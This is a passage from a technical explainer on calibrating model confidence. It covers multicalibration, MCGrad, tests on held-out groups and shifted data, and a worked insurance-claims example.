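Σ(f − p)² − Σ(f + d − p)² = 2d·Σ(p − f) − m·d² = m·d².

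Every update therefore lowers the total by m·d², whatever it does to other cells. In the example, the first update has m = 200 and d = −0.20, so it lowers the total by 8, or 0.02 per question. The algorithm skips small cells and small errors, so each update lowers the total by at least a fixed amount. The total can't fall below zero, so the number of updates is finite.

In practice, the algorithm can only estimate each cell's accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that with good enough estimates, each update still lowers the total by at least α²m/16. The algorithm therefore makes at most 16/(α³λγ) updates, where λ is the width of the bins and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, this worst-case limit is 1.6 million updates.

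Multicalibration also need not reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that every model has an α-multicalibrated counterpart whose mean squared error exceeds the original's by less than 6α.

The algorithm can need many labels. It uses the same labels to choose which cells to correct and by how much, so it tends to pick cells that look wrong by chance. The original paper limits this with a technique from differential privacy, which adds noise to the comparisons and reveals a cell's accuracy only if the current confidence is clearly wrong. The number of labels that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows about 45-fold when α halves and almost threefold when the smallest group halves in size.

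### Language-model confidence

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) used multicalibration to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. A set of questions and answers doesn't come with groups, so they created some by clustering the questions by the similarity of their text embeddings. They also created groups by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge.

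They found that the plain algorithm overfits, and made three changes:

- Each cell contains all of a group's items above or below some confidence, rather than those in one narrow bin, so more labels determine each update.
- Each update fits a scale and a shift to the cell's logits, as Platt scaling does, instead of adding a constant.
- The algorithm stops when squared error on separate validation items no longer falls, or when the next cell is too small.

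The table gives Brier scores averaged over four open models from 2022 and 2023, with groups formed by clustering. The single map is Platt scaling on logits, fitted by minimizing squared error instead of log loss.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Single map | Offset per group | Plain multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
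| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The plain algorithm did worse than the single global map on all six datasets. The modified version tied with the single map on two datasets and did better on the other four, but by no more than 0.004 in Brier score. The single map had already lowered the Brier score by 0.025 to 0.27.

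A much simpler method did about as well as the modified algorithm. It uses logistic regression to fit one offset per group, all at once, and adds to each item's logit the offsets of every group the item belongs to. The method works with overlapping groups but is designed only for multiaccuracy. In the contract example, it would give confidences of 0.46, 0.54, 0.64 and 0.70. These are right on average for contract questions and for German questions, but three of the four rows are still wrong by 0.06.

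Multicalibration had a clearer advantage within topics. Detommaso and colleagues measured the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy in 16 topics of MMLU, a set of exam questions, using groups that came from the yes-or-no questions. Across topics, this error averaged 0.091 before correction, 0.027 with the single map, 0.041 with the plain algorithm and 0.023 with the modified one. The modified algorithm had a lower error than the single map in every topic, but the single map again produced most of the improvement over the original confidences.

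### Groups based on reasoning

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example in which topics were the wrong groups. They had multicalibrated a predictor of correctness by topic. Among new computer-security answers with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, it looked accurate:

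| | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in the bin | 0.761 | 0.747 |
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 0.756 | 0.500 |
| Other answers | 0.764 | 0.906 |

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it weighed several plausible answers in that reasoning, its final answer was right only half the time. Within the bin, the model was overconfident on these questions and underconfident on the rest. The errors cancelled, so no correction based only on topic and confidence could fix them.

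Fedorova and colleagues therefore also grouped answers by the reasoning behind them. To form these groups, a second language model answered a fixed list of questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using four question sets. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with multicalibration by topic alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same.

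Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, compared with a correction that used confidence alone. This suggests that much of the apparent variation between topics came from how the model reasoned.

The paper also proves that extra groups can lower squared error only if they reveal errors that the existing groups don't. Adding finer topics would therefore be useless if accuracy didn't vary between them.

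The method only requires the written reasoning to keep the same statistical relationship with errors, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. But the second model must label every new response as well as the calibration data, which adds cost and delay.

### MCGrad

All these methods still require someone to list the groups, and the search for failing cells is slow when the list is long. MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age, country and occupation, and uses decision trees to search for the groups.

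A decision tree sorts items with a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns one output to each final category, or leaf. MCGrad gives the trees the model's current confidence as an extra feature, so a leaf can describe both a group and a confidence range, such as German contract questions with a confidence above 0.6. Gradient boosting adds many small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

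The method works in rounds:

1. Convert the current confidences to logits.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the outcomes from the features and the current confidence. Their output is an amount to add to each item's logit.
3. Multiply all the new logits by the number θ that gives the lowest log loss.
4. Convert the logits back to confidences and compute log loss on validation items. If it has fallen, start another round with the new confidences. If not, discard this round and stop.
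5. Repeat the chosen number of rounds on all the data, including the validation items.

More than one round is needed because changing confidences creates new cells, as the second update did in the contract example. If the first round raises validation loss, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

The rescaling in step 3 is temperature scaling with T = 1/θ. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, which leaves the logits slightly too small overall. Multiplying them all by θ corrects this directly, whereas trees would need many splits to do the same. In the experiments, removing the rescaling had only mild effects on the results, but including it speeds up training on large datasets by reducing the number of rounds.

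MCGrad also avoids leaves with too little information by requiring the sum of p(1 − p) over the items in a leaf to be at least 20. That takes 80 items at a confidence of 0.5 but about 2,020 at 0.99. Without this rule, if the very confident predictions in a leaf all happened to be right, MCGrad could push them to near certainty.

#### Benchmark results

Tax and colleagues corrected logistic regression models on 11 public datasets, ranging from 11,079 to 3.2 million records. They computed MCE, the largest standardised error in any group, both for a large set of automatically generated groups and for the fewer than 15 groups per dataset that earlier researchers had chosen.

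| Correction | Average fall in MCE, generated groups | Average fall in MCE, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees with listed groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for the generated groups, but on only 5 for the listed groups. An algorithm that uses the important groups directly may do as well when they are already known. With 1,000 groups, though, MCGrad was faster, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the other boosted-tree method and 5,019 for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm.

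MCGrad also improved log loss by 10.4% on average. Part of this gain came from a stronger model rather than better calibration, because boosted trees can learn patterns in the features that logistic regression misses. Comparing MCGrad with boosted trees trained directly on the outcomes would have shown how large that part was.

#### Results at Meta

Meta ran A/B tests on live traffic for 27 models that already used Platt scaling, comparing the existing version of each with one with MCGrad. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the 27, and Meta adopted it for those models.

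Each test used the metric that mattered for that model, so the result shows better predictions, not specifically better calibration. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, rose for 24 models and didn't change for the rest. Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change that ranking, so these gains must come from the features. Brier scores were available for three models and fell by 0.45%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

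On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. ECE improved for 86.0% of them and log loss for 88.7%, and the median change in ECE was a 54% decrease. These comparisons don't show an advantage over Platt scaling, because the baseline was the same model without MCGrad.

ECE rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth of models, and by at least 26% in the worst tenth of a later set of 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these cases and attributed most of them to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data, such as drawing them from different populations. Early stopping can't protect against these mistakes because its validation items come from the same data as the training items.

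The evidence that MCGrad improves multicalibration comes from tests on public datasets, and the code is also public. Seven of the eight authors work for Meta, which uses MCGrad in hundreds of its models. The results from those models don't include any measure of calibration by group, and outsiders can't check them.

### When models are already multicalibrated

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found much less need for such corrections. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, mostly from attributes such as race, sex and age, and measured smoothed ECE in the worst group. They compared the uncorrected model with standard corrections, the Hébert-Johnson algorithm and a newer family of algorithms based on two-player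 games.

Their main finding is that tabular models which are well calibrated overall tend to be well calibrated within groups too. The table gives the worst group's error on MEPS, a set of medical survey data:

| Model | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
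| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models, which were already well calibrated. Both helped the last three, although isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement for naive Bayes. On three other tabular datasets, multicalibration improved well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where the worst group's error fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

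The Hébert-Johnson algorithm has the same error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%) for all six models. The search for good settings included the option of reserving all the training data for the correction. That option was probably selected here, which would leave the original model with no training data and make the result independent of it. About 83% of the people in MEPS have the negative outcome, so the corrected models were hardly more accurate than always predicting that outcome.

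Noise may also hide real improvements on MEPS. Hansen and colleagues allowed groups as small as 0.5% of a dataset, or about 55 people in MEPS, and fewer in the test data. With so few people, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

#### Text and images

Multicalibration helped more on text and images. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. For a small network trained on Amazon reviews, the algorithm lowered this error from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, but also reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

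Isotonic regression still helped in four of the six experiments. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms lowered it only to 0.043. A correction that doesn't use group membership can therefore improve all groups when they share the same error.

#### The cost in data and time

Labels reserved for multicalibration are not available for training the model. For neural networks on HMDA, the worst group's calibration error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues reserved 40% of the training data for multicalibration, but accuracy was highest when they reserved 10%. The difference in accuracy was about 2%. Using the same data for training and multicalibration sometimes worked, but on a credit-card dataset it raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

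The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and many settings gave no improvement. Trying every setting took one to two hours for a typical calibration set of 100,000 items. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend first trying isotonic regression or another standard correction, then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

#### The disagreement with MCGrad

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict two of these conclusions. In their tests, isotonic regression was much less effective than MCGrad, and multicalibration did not require sacrificing predictive performance.

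The two studies disagree partly because Hansen and colleagues did not test MCGrad, which appeared later. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm did poorly in both studies. The studies also agree on MEPS, the smallest dataset, where Tax and colleagues found little evidence of miscalibration and MCGrad lowered MCE by only 2.8%.

The studies also use different measures. Hansen and colleagues report the size of the error, whereas MCE grows with the amount of data for the same error. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2, an error of 0.01 is 0.7 standard deviations in a group of 1,000 people and 22 in a group of a million. On a dataset with millions of records, a correction can greatly reduce MCE by removing an error that Hansen and colleagues would call marginal. Whether an error of 0.01 is worth correcting depends on how many decisions it affects, which helps explain why a company that makes over a million such predictions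 per second would care.

### Correction with incomplete labels

An evaluator may know the outcome for only some items. For example, a hospital may have confirmed cases of a disease and many patients whose status is unknown, but no confirmed healthy patients. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to measure and correct the error in each cell from such data.

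The method requires the overall share of positives, which must come from another source. Suppose 20% of all patients have the disease, and 10% of the confirmed cases fall into one cell, defined by a group and a confidence bin. If the confirmed cases are typical of all cases, 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of all patients are positives in that cell. If 5% of all patients are in the cell, its true rate is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. A mean confidence of 0.60 there would be too high by 0.20, and the algorithm can lower it without any confirmed negatives. An error in the assumed 20% would affect the estimated rate in every cell.

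Futami and Ishida also adapted temperature scaling and Platt scaling to incomplete labels in the same way, and compared all three methods. On tabular data with complete labels, correction did not always lower the largest group-bin error, even when they used validation data to choose the best of the three methods. They attribute this partly to many models having small errors before correction, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues. Models trained on incomplete labels started with larger errors, so correction could reduce them more.

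Futami and Ishida also tested larger models on face photographs and online comments. Platt scaling did particularly well on ECE. The multicalibration method was competitive on group-bin error and performed about as well as Platt scaling in several of the photograph tests. Temperature scaling was less reliable in some of those tests, and Futami and Ishida suggest that one global temperature may not be enough to correct errors in subgroups.

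## Testing a correction on groups and data it has not seen

A correction can look good on the items used to fit it and fail in use. Three increasingly demanding tests can reveal this. Random cross-fitting tests the correction on new items from the same mix. Holding out whole groups tests it on topics, languages or customers missing from the calibration set. Using later or shifted data tests it on items that may differ in ways nobody has identified.

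### Random cross-fitting

Cross-fitting on random folds can show that a correction has fitted noise, such as an isotonic map with too many steps. But because the folds contain roughly the same groups in the same proportions, cross-fitting can't detect a correction that would fail on a group missing from the data.

The test is valid only if no labels from the fold being scored are used to fit or choose any part of the system. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, sorted Reddit posts into four categories, such as anxiety and depression, by averaging the probabilities of three language models. They used labels in three steps and gave each step separate folds of the validation data. In each of five rotations, they used one fold to fit a temperature for each model, three to choose the three models and one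 to fit a final temperature for the average. They then scored the whole system on separate test posts.

Near-copies can also make a test on randomly split data too easy. Boulila and colleagues' collection held 262,276 records, of which 113,081 were altered versions of other posts, made by swapping synonyms and deleting words. After an ordinary random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with a training record. A search for similar wording flagged 29.1% of the test records, but 30.0% of the rest still shared an original post with a training record. Keeping each post and all its altered versions on the same side of the split solved the problem.

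Calibration sets need the same precaution. Forecasts of one question at several dates belong in one fold, as do several questions about one document.

### Holding out whole groups

The second test fits the correction without any items from some groups, then scores it on those groups. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used both this test and a random split. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. Each of 20 copies of a model had been trained to keep one word secret, and the oracle had to name that word. With 300 combinations of prompts per word, each oracle answered 6,000 times.

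For the random split, Torrielli and colleagues fitted four corrections on half of the answers and tested them on the other half. For the split by word, they fitted the corrections on 10 words and tested them on the other 10. The table gives ECE for one kind of confidence, the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer.

| Oracle and split | No correction | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Beta |
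|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, random | 0.258 | 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B, unseen words | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, random | 0.138 | 0.096 | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, unseen words | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, random | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unseen words | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
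| Gemma-3-27B, random | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-3-27B, unseen words | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

On the random split, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration all brought ECE to 0.03 or less. Torrielli and colleagues write that all four corrections brought ECE close to zero for almost every kind of confidence, but their figures for temperature scaling are often much higher. When Qwen3.6-27B output its confidence as a number, ECE was still 0.403 after temperature scaling. All four oracles were wrong more often than right when they answered freely, and temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

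On unseen words, the corrections did much less for Qwen3-8B, and all four made Gemma-2-9B worse.

The confidences that Gemma-2-9B stated as numbers show why. It wrote "100" almost every time, so a correction could learn only the average accuracy on the fitting words. The uncorrected ECE of 0.852 on the test words implies an accuracy of 0.148 there. Accuracy over all 20 words was 0.217, so it must have been about 0.286 on the fitting words. A Platt map would then output about 0.286 for every answer, which is 0.138 too high for the harder test words. The reported ECE after correction is 0.139, compared with 0.013 on the random split.

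A random split can even favour the method that does worse on new data. Another confidence measure was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. For Qwen3-8B on the random split, this measure had an ECE of 0.024 after Platt scaling and 0.031 after temperature scaling. On unseen words, its ECE was 0.061 before correction, 0.033 after temperature scaling and 0.094 after Platt scaling. As in the code-revision study, the shift learned by Platt scaling was probably wrong for the new items.

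The small number of groups limits what this test can show. Torrielli and colleagues drew the ten fitting words only once. For Qwen3.6-27B, the fitting and test words were about equally hard, which explains why its results barely differ between the splits. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was about 0.52 on the fitting words and 0.31 on the test words. This oracle's accuracy on individual words ranged from 0.12 to 0.83, so the difference in accuracy between random halves would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The actual difference of about 0.2 was an unlucky draw, so the results for Qwen3-8B probably overstate the usual loss.

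Leaving out each group in turn avoids relying on a single draw of held-out groups and shows how much the result varies. Khan and Misri did this with Laya's seven test sets and found that separate temperatures helped less than on random splits. A group that first appears in use has no correction of its own, so the test should also include the correction it would receive.

### One temperature in other languages

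A model's accuracy, the mix of groups and the spread of confidences can all change at once in a new setting. Testing on data from that setting shows whether the correction still works there, but not which change affected calibration or how well the correction will work in another setting.

In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested whether a temperature fitted in English works in other languages. They compared models that choose between listed options, like Laya, with the general Qwen language models that some of them were built from. For each base model and task, they fitted one temperature on English examples and applied it unchanged in twelve languages, including English. In the MASSIVE task, models sort requests to a digital assistant into 60 kinds. In the XNLI task, they judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

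| Base model and task | English temperature | ECE before, range over languages | ECE after, range over languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, MASSIVE | 0.65 | 0.132–0.199 | 0.029–0.088 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MASSIVE | 0.68 | 0.124–0.254 | 0.027–0.087 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, XNLI | 1.24 | 0.134–0.347 | 0.116–0.299 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, XNLI | 0.22 | 0.059–0.329 | 0.035–0.283 |

On MASSIVE, a single temperature fitted on English removed more than half of the error at both ends of the range. It helped much less on XNLI, where the languages differed more before correction. The temperatures also did not transfer between tasks. Qwen3.5-9B needed 0.68 for one and 0.22 for the other, so no single value would have worked well for both.

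A lower ECE doesn't guarantee that a confidence cut-off will keep errors near the intended rate. For the finished decision models, Šuppa and Kopčan fitted a temperature on half of the English development data and chose a cut-off on the other half, aiming for 5% errors among accepted answers. On English XNLI test questions, 2.3% to 5.1% of accepted answers were wrong for the six models they could assess. With the same cut-offs, 7.8% to 12.4% of accepted answers were wrong in German and French.

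On MASSIVE, the error rate mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer answers. Jev's cut-off accepted 46.8% of English requests but only 10.8% of Swahili ones. Tests of a cut-off on shifted data therefore need to record both the error rate and the share accepted.

### One temperature for an average of models

In the mental-health study, one final temperature worked well on posts like those used to fit it. Each of the three language models was overconfident and needed a temperature between 1.33 and 1.45. But the average of the corrected models was underconfident, because averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle when their predictions differ.

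A final temperature of 0.886 lowered ECE on 22,380 test posts from 0.0063 to 0.0033 (95% interval for the reduction 0.0002 to 0.0058). In all five rotations, the best temperature was below 1 and ECE fell. ECE also fell when measured in six other ways, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of bins.

The improvement is consistent but small. Log loss fell from 0.1447 to 0.1436, and the Brier score was unchanged to four decimal places. By the earlier rough formula, a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy could average an ECE of up to 0.005 by chance, so hardly any measurable calibration error remained.

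The averaged model needed the opposite correction on an outside collection, also from Reddit. Boulila and colleagues divided these 1,808 posts about depression and suicidal ideation into two parts with no authors in common. The model was overconfident on them and needed a temperature of 1.50, so keeping 0.886 would have made it more overconfident. Refitting the temperature on 892 of the posts halved ECE on the other 916, from 0.066 to 0.033. An ECE of 0.033 is about what chance alone would produce on that many posts.

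The method therefore transferred, while the fitted number did not. A few hundred labels from the new setting were enough to replace it.

### A fixed slope that helped one forecaster and hurt another

Two forecasting studies allow a stricter comparison because they used exactly the same correction. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which language-model agents search the news and estimate the probability of an event. They found that the forecasts were too close to 0.5, which they attribute to the models' training on human feedback. For example, an event with a true probability of 0.85 might receive a forecast of 0.60.

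Their correction multiplies the logit of each forecast by √3, or about 1.73, and adds no shift. This is temperature scaling with T = 0.58, and it raises a forecast of 0.70 to 0.81. They took √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid overfitting their benchmark. The table gives Brier scores on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The uncorrected average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 on these questions.

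| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

For the middle column, Alur and colleagues left the forecast being scored out of the fit. When fitted on another benchmark instead, Platt scaling lost about half of its improvement and isotonic regression lost about six sevenths. The fixed slope did better than either correction fitted on another benchmark.

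The same slope made a later system from the same laboratory worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They give no interval for this difference, so chance may account for part of it.

Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues seem to have corrected single forecasts. In one appendix, Yuan and colleagues call the input an ensemble mean, but its Brier score is that of the single forecasts, not that of the average of ten, which was 0.1417.

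This could reverse the result. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.85, and half of the single forecasts are 0.50 and half are 0.90, so their average is 0.70.

| | Before | After a slope of √3 | Expected Brier score before | Expected Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Single forecasts | 0.50 or 0.90 | 0.50 or 0.98 | 0.190 | 0.197 |

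The average is underconfident, so the slope moves it closer to the truth. Among the single forecasts, the slope leaves 0.50 unchanged and raises 0.90, which was already too high, to 0.98.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it. Yuan and colleagues don't report the slope's effect on their own average of ten. The systems also used different questions and search tools. GPT-5.1's prompt included a request for well-calibrated forecasts and a warning that the scoring penalises overconfidence, which may have affected how far its forecasts were from 0.5.

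A constant borrowed from another system is a guess about the new system's error, and it can be tested on past questions with known outcomes. Among Murphy's forecasting models, calibration clearly helped one but gave another no measurable gain.

### Reporting each condition separately

A pooled result can hide the conditions in which a correction fails. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) therefore compares temperature scaling with isotonic regression in four controlled conditions from one experimental corpus. One of its measures is the calibration slope β in

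logit(P(Y = 1)) = α + β·logit(q),

where q is the corrected probability. As in Cox's 1958 test, a slope above 1 means that the probabilities vary too little. In the forecasting case, multiplying logits by √3 would be right only if the slope of the uncorrected forecasts was near 1.73.

The study also reports AUC to separate changes in ranking from changes in calibration. Comparing results across four conditions from one corpus can show that an advantage depends on the condition, but it is a weaker test than using data from another source.

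Shifted data can also contain confidences outside the range of the calibration set. The implementation of isotonic regression in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* gives such items the output at the nearest end of that range. If the highest calibration confidence was 0.97 and it was corrected to 0.92, every new item at 0.99 would also get 0.92. Temperature and Platt scaling instead extend their fitted curves beyond the range, which may be no more accurate. Determining which is better requires labels from the new range.

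### Choosing a correction

The best correction depends on the pattern of error, the number of labels and whether the system knows each new item's group. The simplest correction that removes the important errors is usually the safest for new data because it fits the least noise.

1. **Leave the model alone** if its errors, overall and by group and confidence level, are no larger than chance would produce or too small to affect any decision. Hansen and colleagues found many tabular models in this state. An unclear result in a small group calls for more labels.
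2. **Use one global map** if the groups need similar corrections and the error follows a line in logit coordinates. Choose Platt scaling on logits if the error includes a shift, and temperature scaling if it doesn't. A few hundred labels are usually enough.
3. **Use a more flexible score-only map** if the groups agree but the error bends with confidence. Start with beta calibration, and consider isotonic regression with several thousand labels.
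4. **Use separate maps** if groups need different corrections, every new item has a known group and the groups don't overlap. A group should get its own shift only if its remaining signed gap exceeds the standard error of its accuracy. Smaller groups can keep the global map or share strength through partial pooling.
5. **Try multicalibration** if many or overlapping groups still have errors and there are thousands of labels. It should beat a simple regression with one offset per group on held-out data.

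If the system doesn't know each new item's group, it may recover part of the benefit of group-specific correction by predicting the group with a classifier or by basing the correction on other recorded features. If neither works, the global correction is the best practical option, and users should see the errors that remain in each group.

The best correction for one kind of data may not be the best for another. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared corrections for five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression worked best for four. Platt scaling halved ECE for the two worst-calibrated models but slightly worsened an already well-calibrated one. Temperature scaling failed on tree models trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which had pushed their probabilities into two clusters. The weighting probably also made a shift necessary,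 as undersampling did in the fraud example.

### The procedure applied to one model

Suppose an insurer's model decides whether a policy covers a claim and gives each answer a confidence of 0.70 or 0.90. The insurer has 2,400 labelled claims, and its system records the type of every new claim. In the labelled set, half the claims of each type have a confidence of 0.70 and half have 0.90. The last column gives the standard error from step 4.

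| | Claims | Accuracy at 0.70 | Accuracy at 0.90 | Signed gap before | Signed gap after one Platt map | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.100 | +0.051 | 0.012 |
| Motor | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.91 | −0.010 | −0.059 | 0.013 |
| Travel | 200 | 0.66 | 0.87 | +0.035 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| All | 2,400 | 0.651 | 0.852 | +0.049 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

Pooled ECE is 0.049, while a perfectly calibrated model would average 0.009 by chance, so the insurer should recalibrate the model. A single Platt map with a = 0.83 and b = −0.08 lowers 0.70 to 0.651 and 0.90 to 0.852, and brings pooled ECE to zero.

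This map halves the error on home claims but worsens calibration on motor claims, which were well calibrated before and are now underconfident by 0.059, more than four standard errors. A more flexible map that uses only the score can't fix this, because all three claim types have the same two confidence values.

The insurer knows the type of each claim, so it can treat the types separately:

- Home claims get their own Platt map, with a = 0.73 and b = −0.21. It changes 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.80.
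- Motor claims keep their original confidences, since their gap of −0.010 is smaller than its standard error.
- Travel claims use the pooled map. The remaining gap of −0.014 is less than half its standard error, so 200 labels can't justify a separate correction.

On these claims, macro-ECE is 0.048 with no correction, 0.041 with the single map and 0.008 with the separate treatment. The last figure is too low because the home map was fitted to the same claims. With random cross-fitting, ECE on home claims falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

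The claims come from eight branches, so the insurer next fits the correction for home claims on seven branches and tests it on the eighth, leaving out each branch in turn. Each branch has 150 home claims, and on a sample that size even a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.04. The correction lowers the average ECE on the left-out branches from 0.11 to 0.05, and it helps in seven of the eight. This is good evidence that the correction would work for home claims in a new branch.

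If the errors had also differed by branch, the three claim types and eight branches would have formed eleven overlapping groups. Fitting a separate map for each of the 24 combinations would leave only 25 claims for each travel map. The insurer could instead fit one offset for each type and one for each branch, and try multicalibration if large errors remained in particular combinations.

In the next quarter, the insurer labels 300 new home claims, again half at each confidence. The corrected confidences average 0.70, but only 192 answers (64%) are right. The gap of 0.06 is more than twice its standard error of 0.026, so the home map no longer fits. Accuracy has fallen overall, and 300 labels are enough to refit the shift while keeping the slope. Lowering the logits by a further 0.29 moves the two outputs from 0.60 to 0.53 and from 0.80 to 0.75, so their average matches the observed accuracy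 of 0.64. The insurer should then check the new shift on claims it did not use to fit it.
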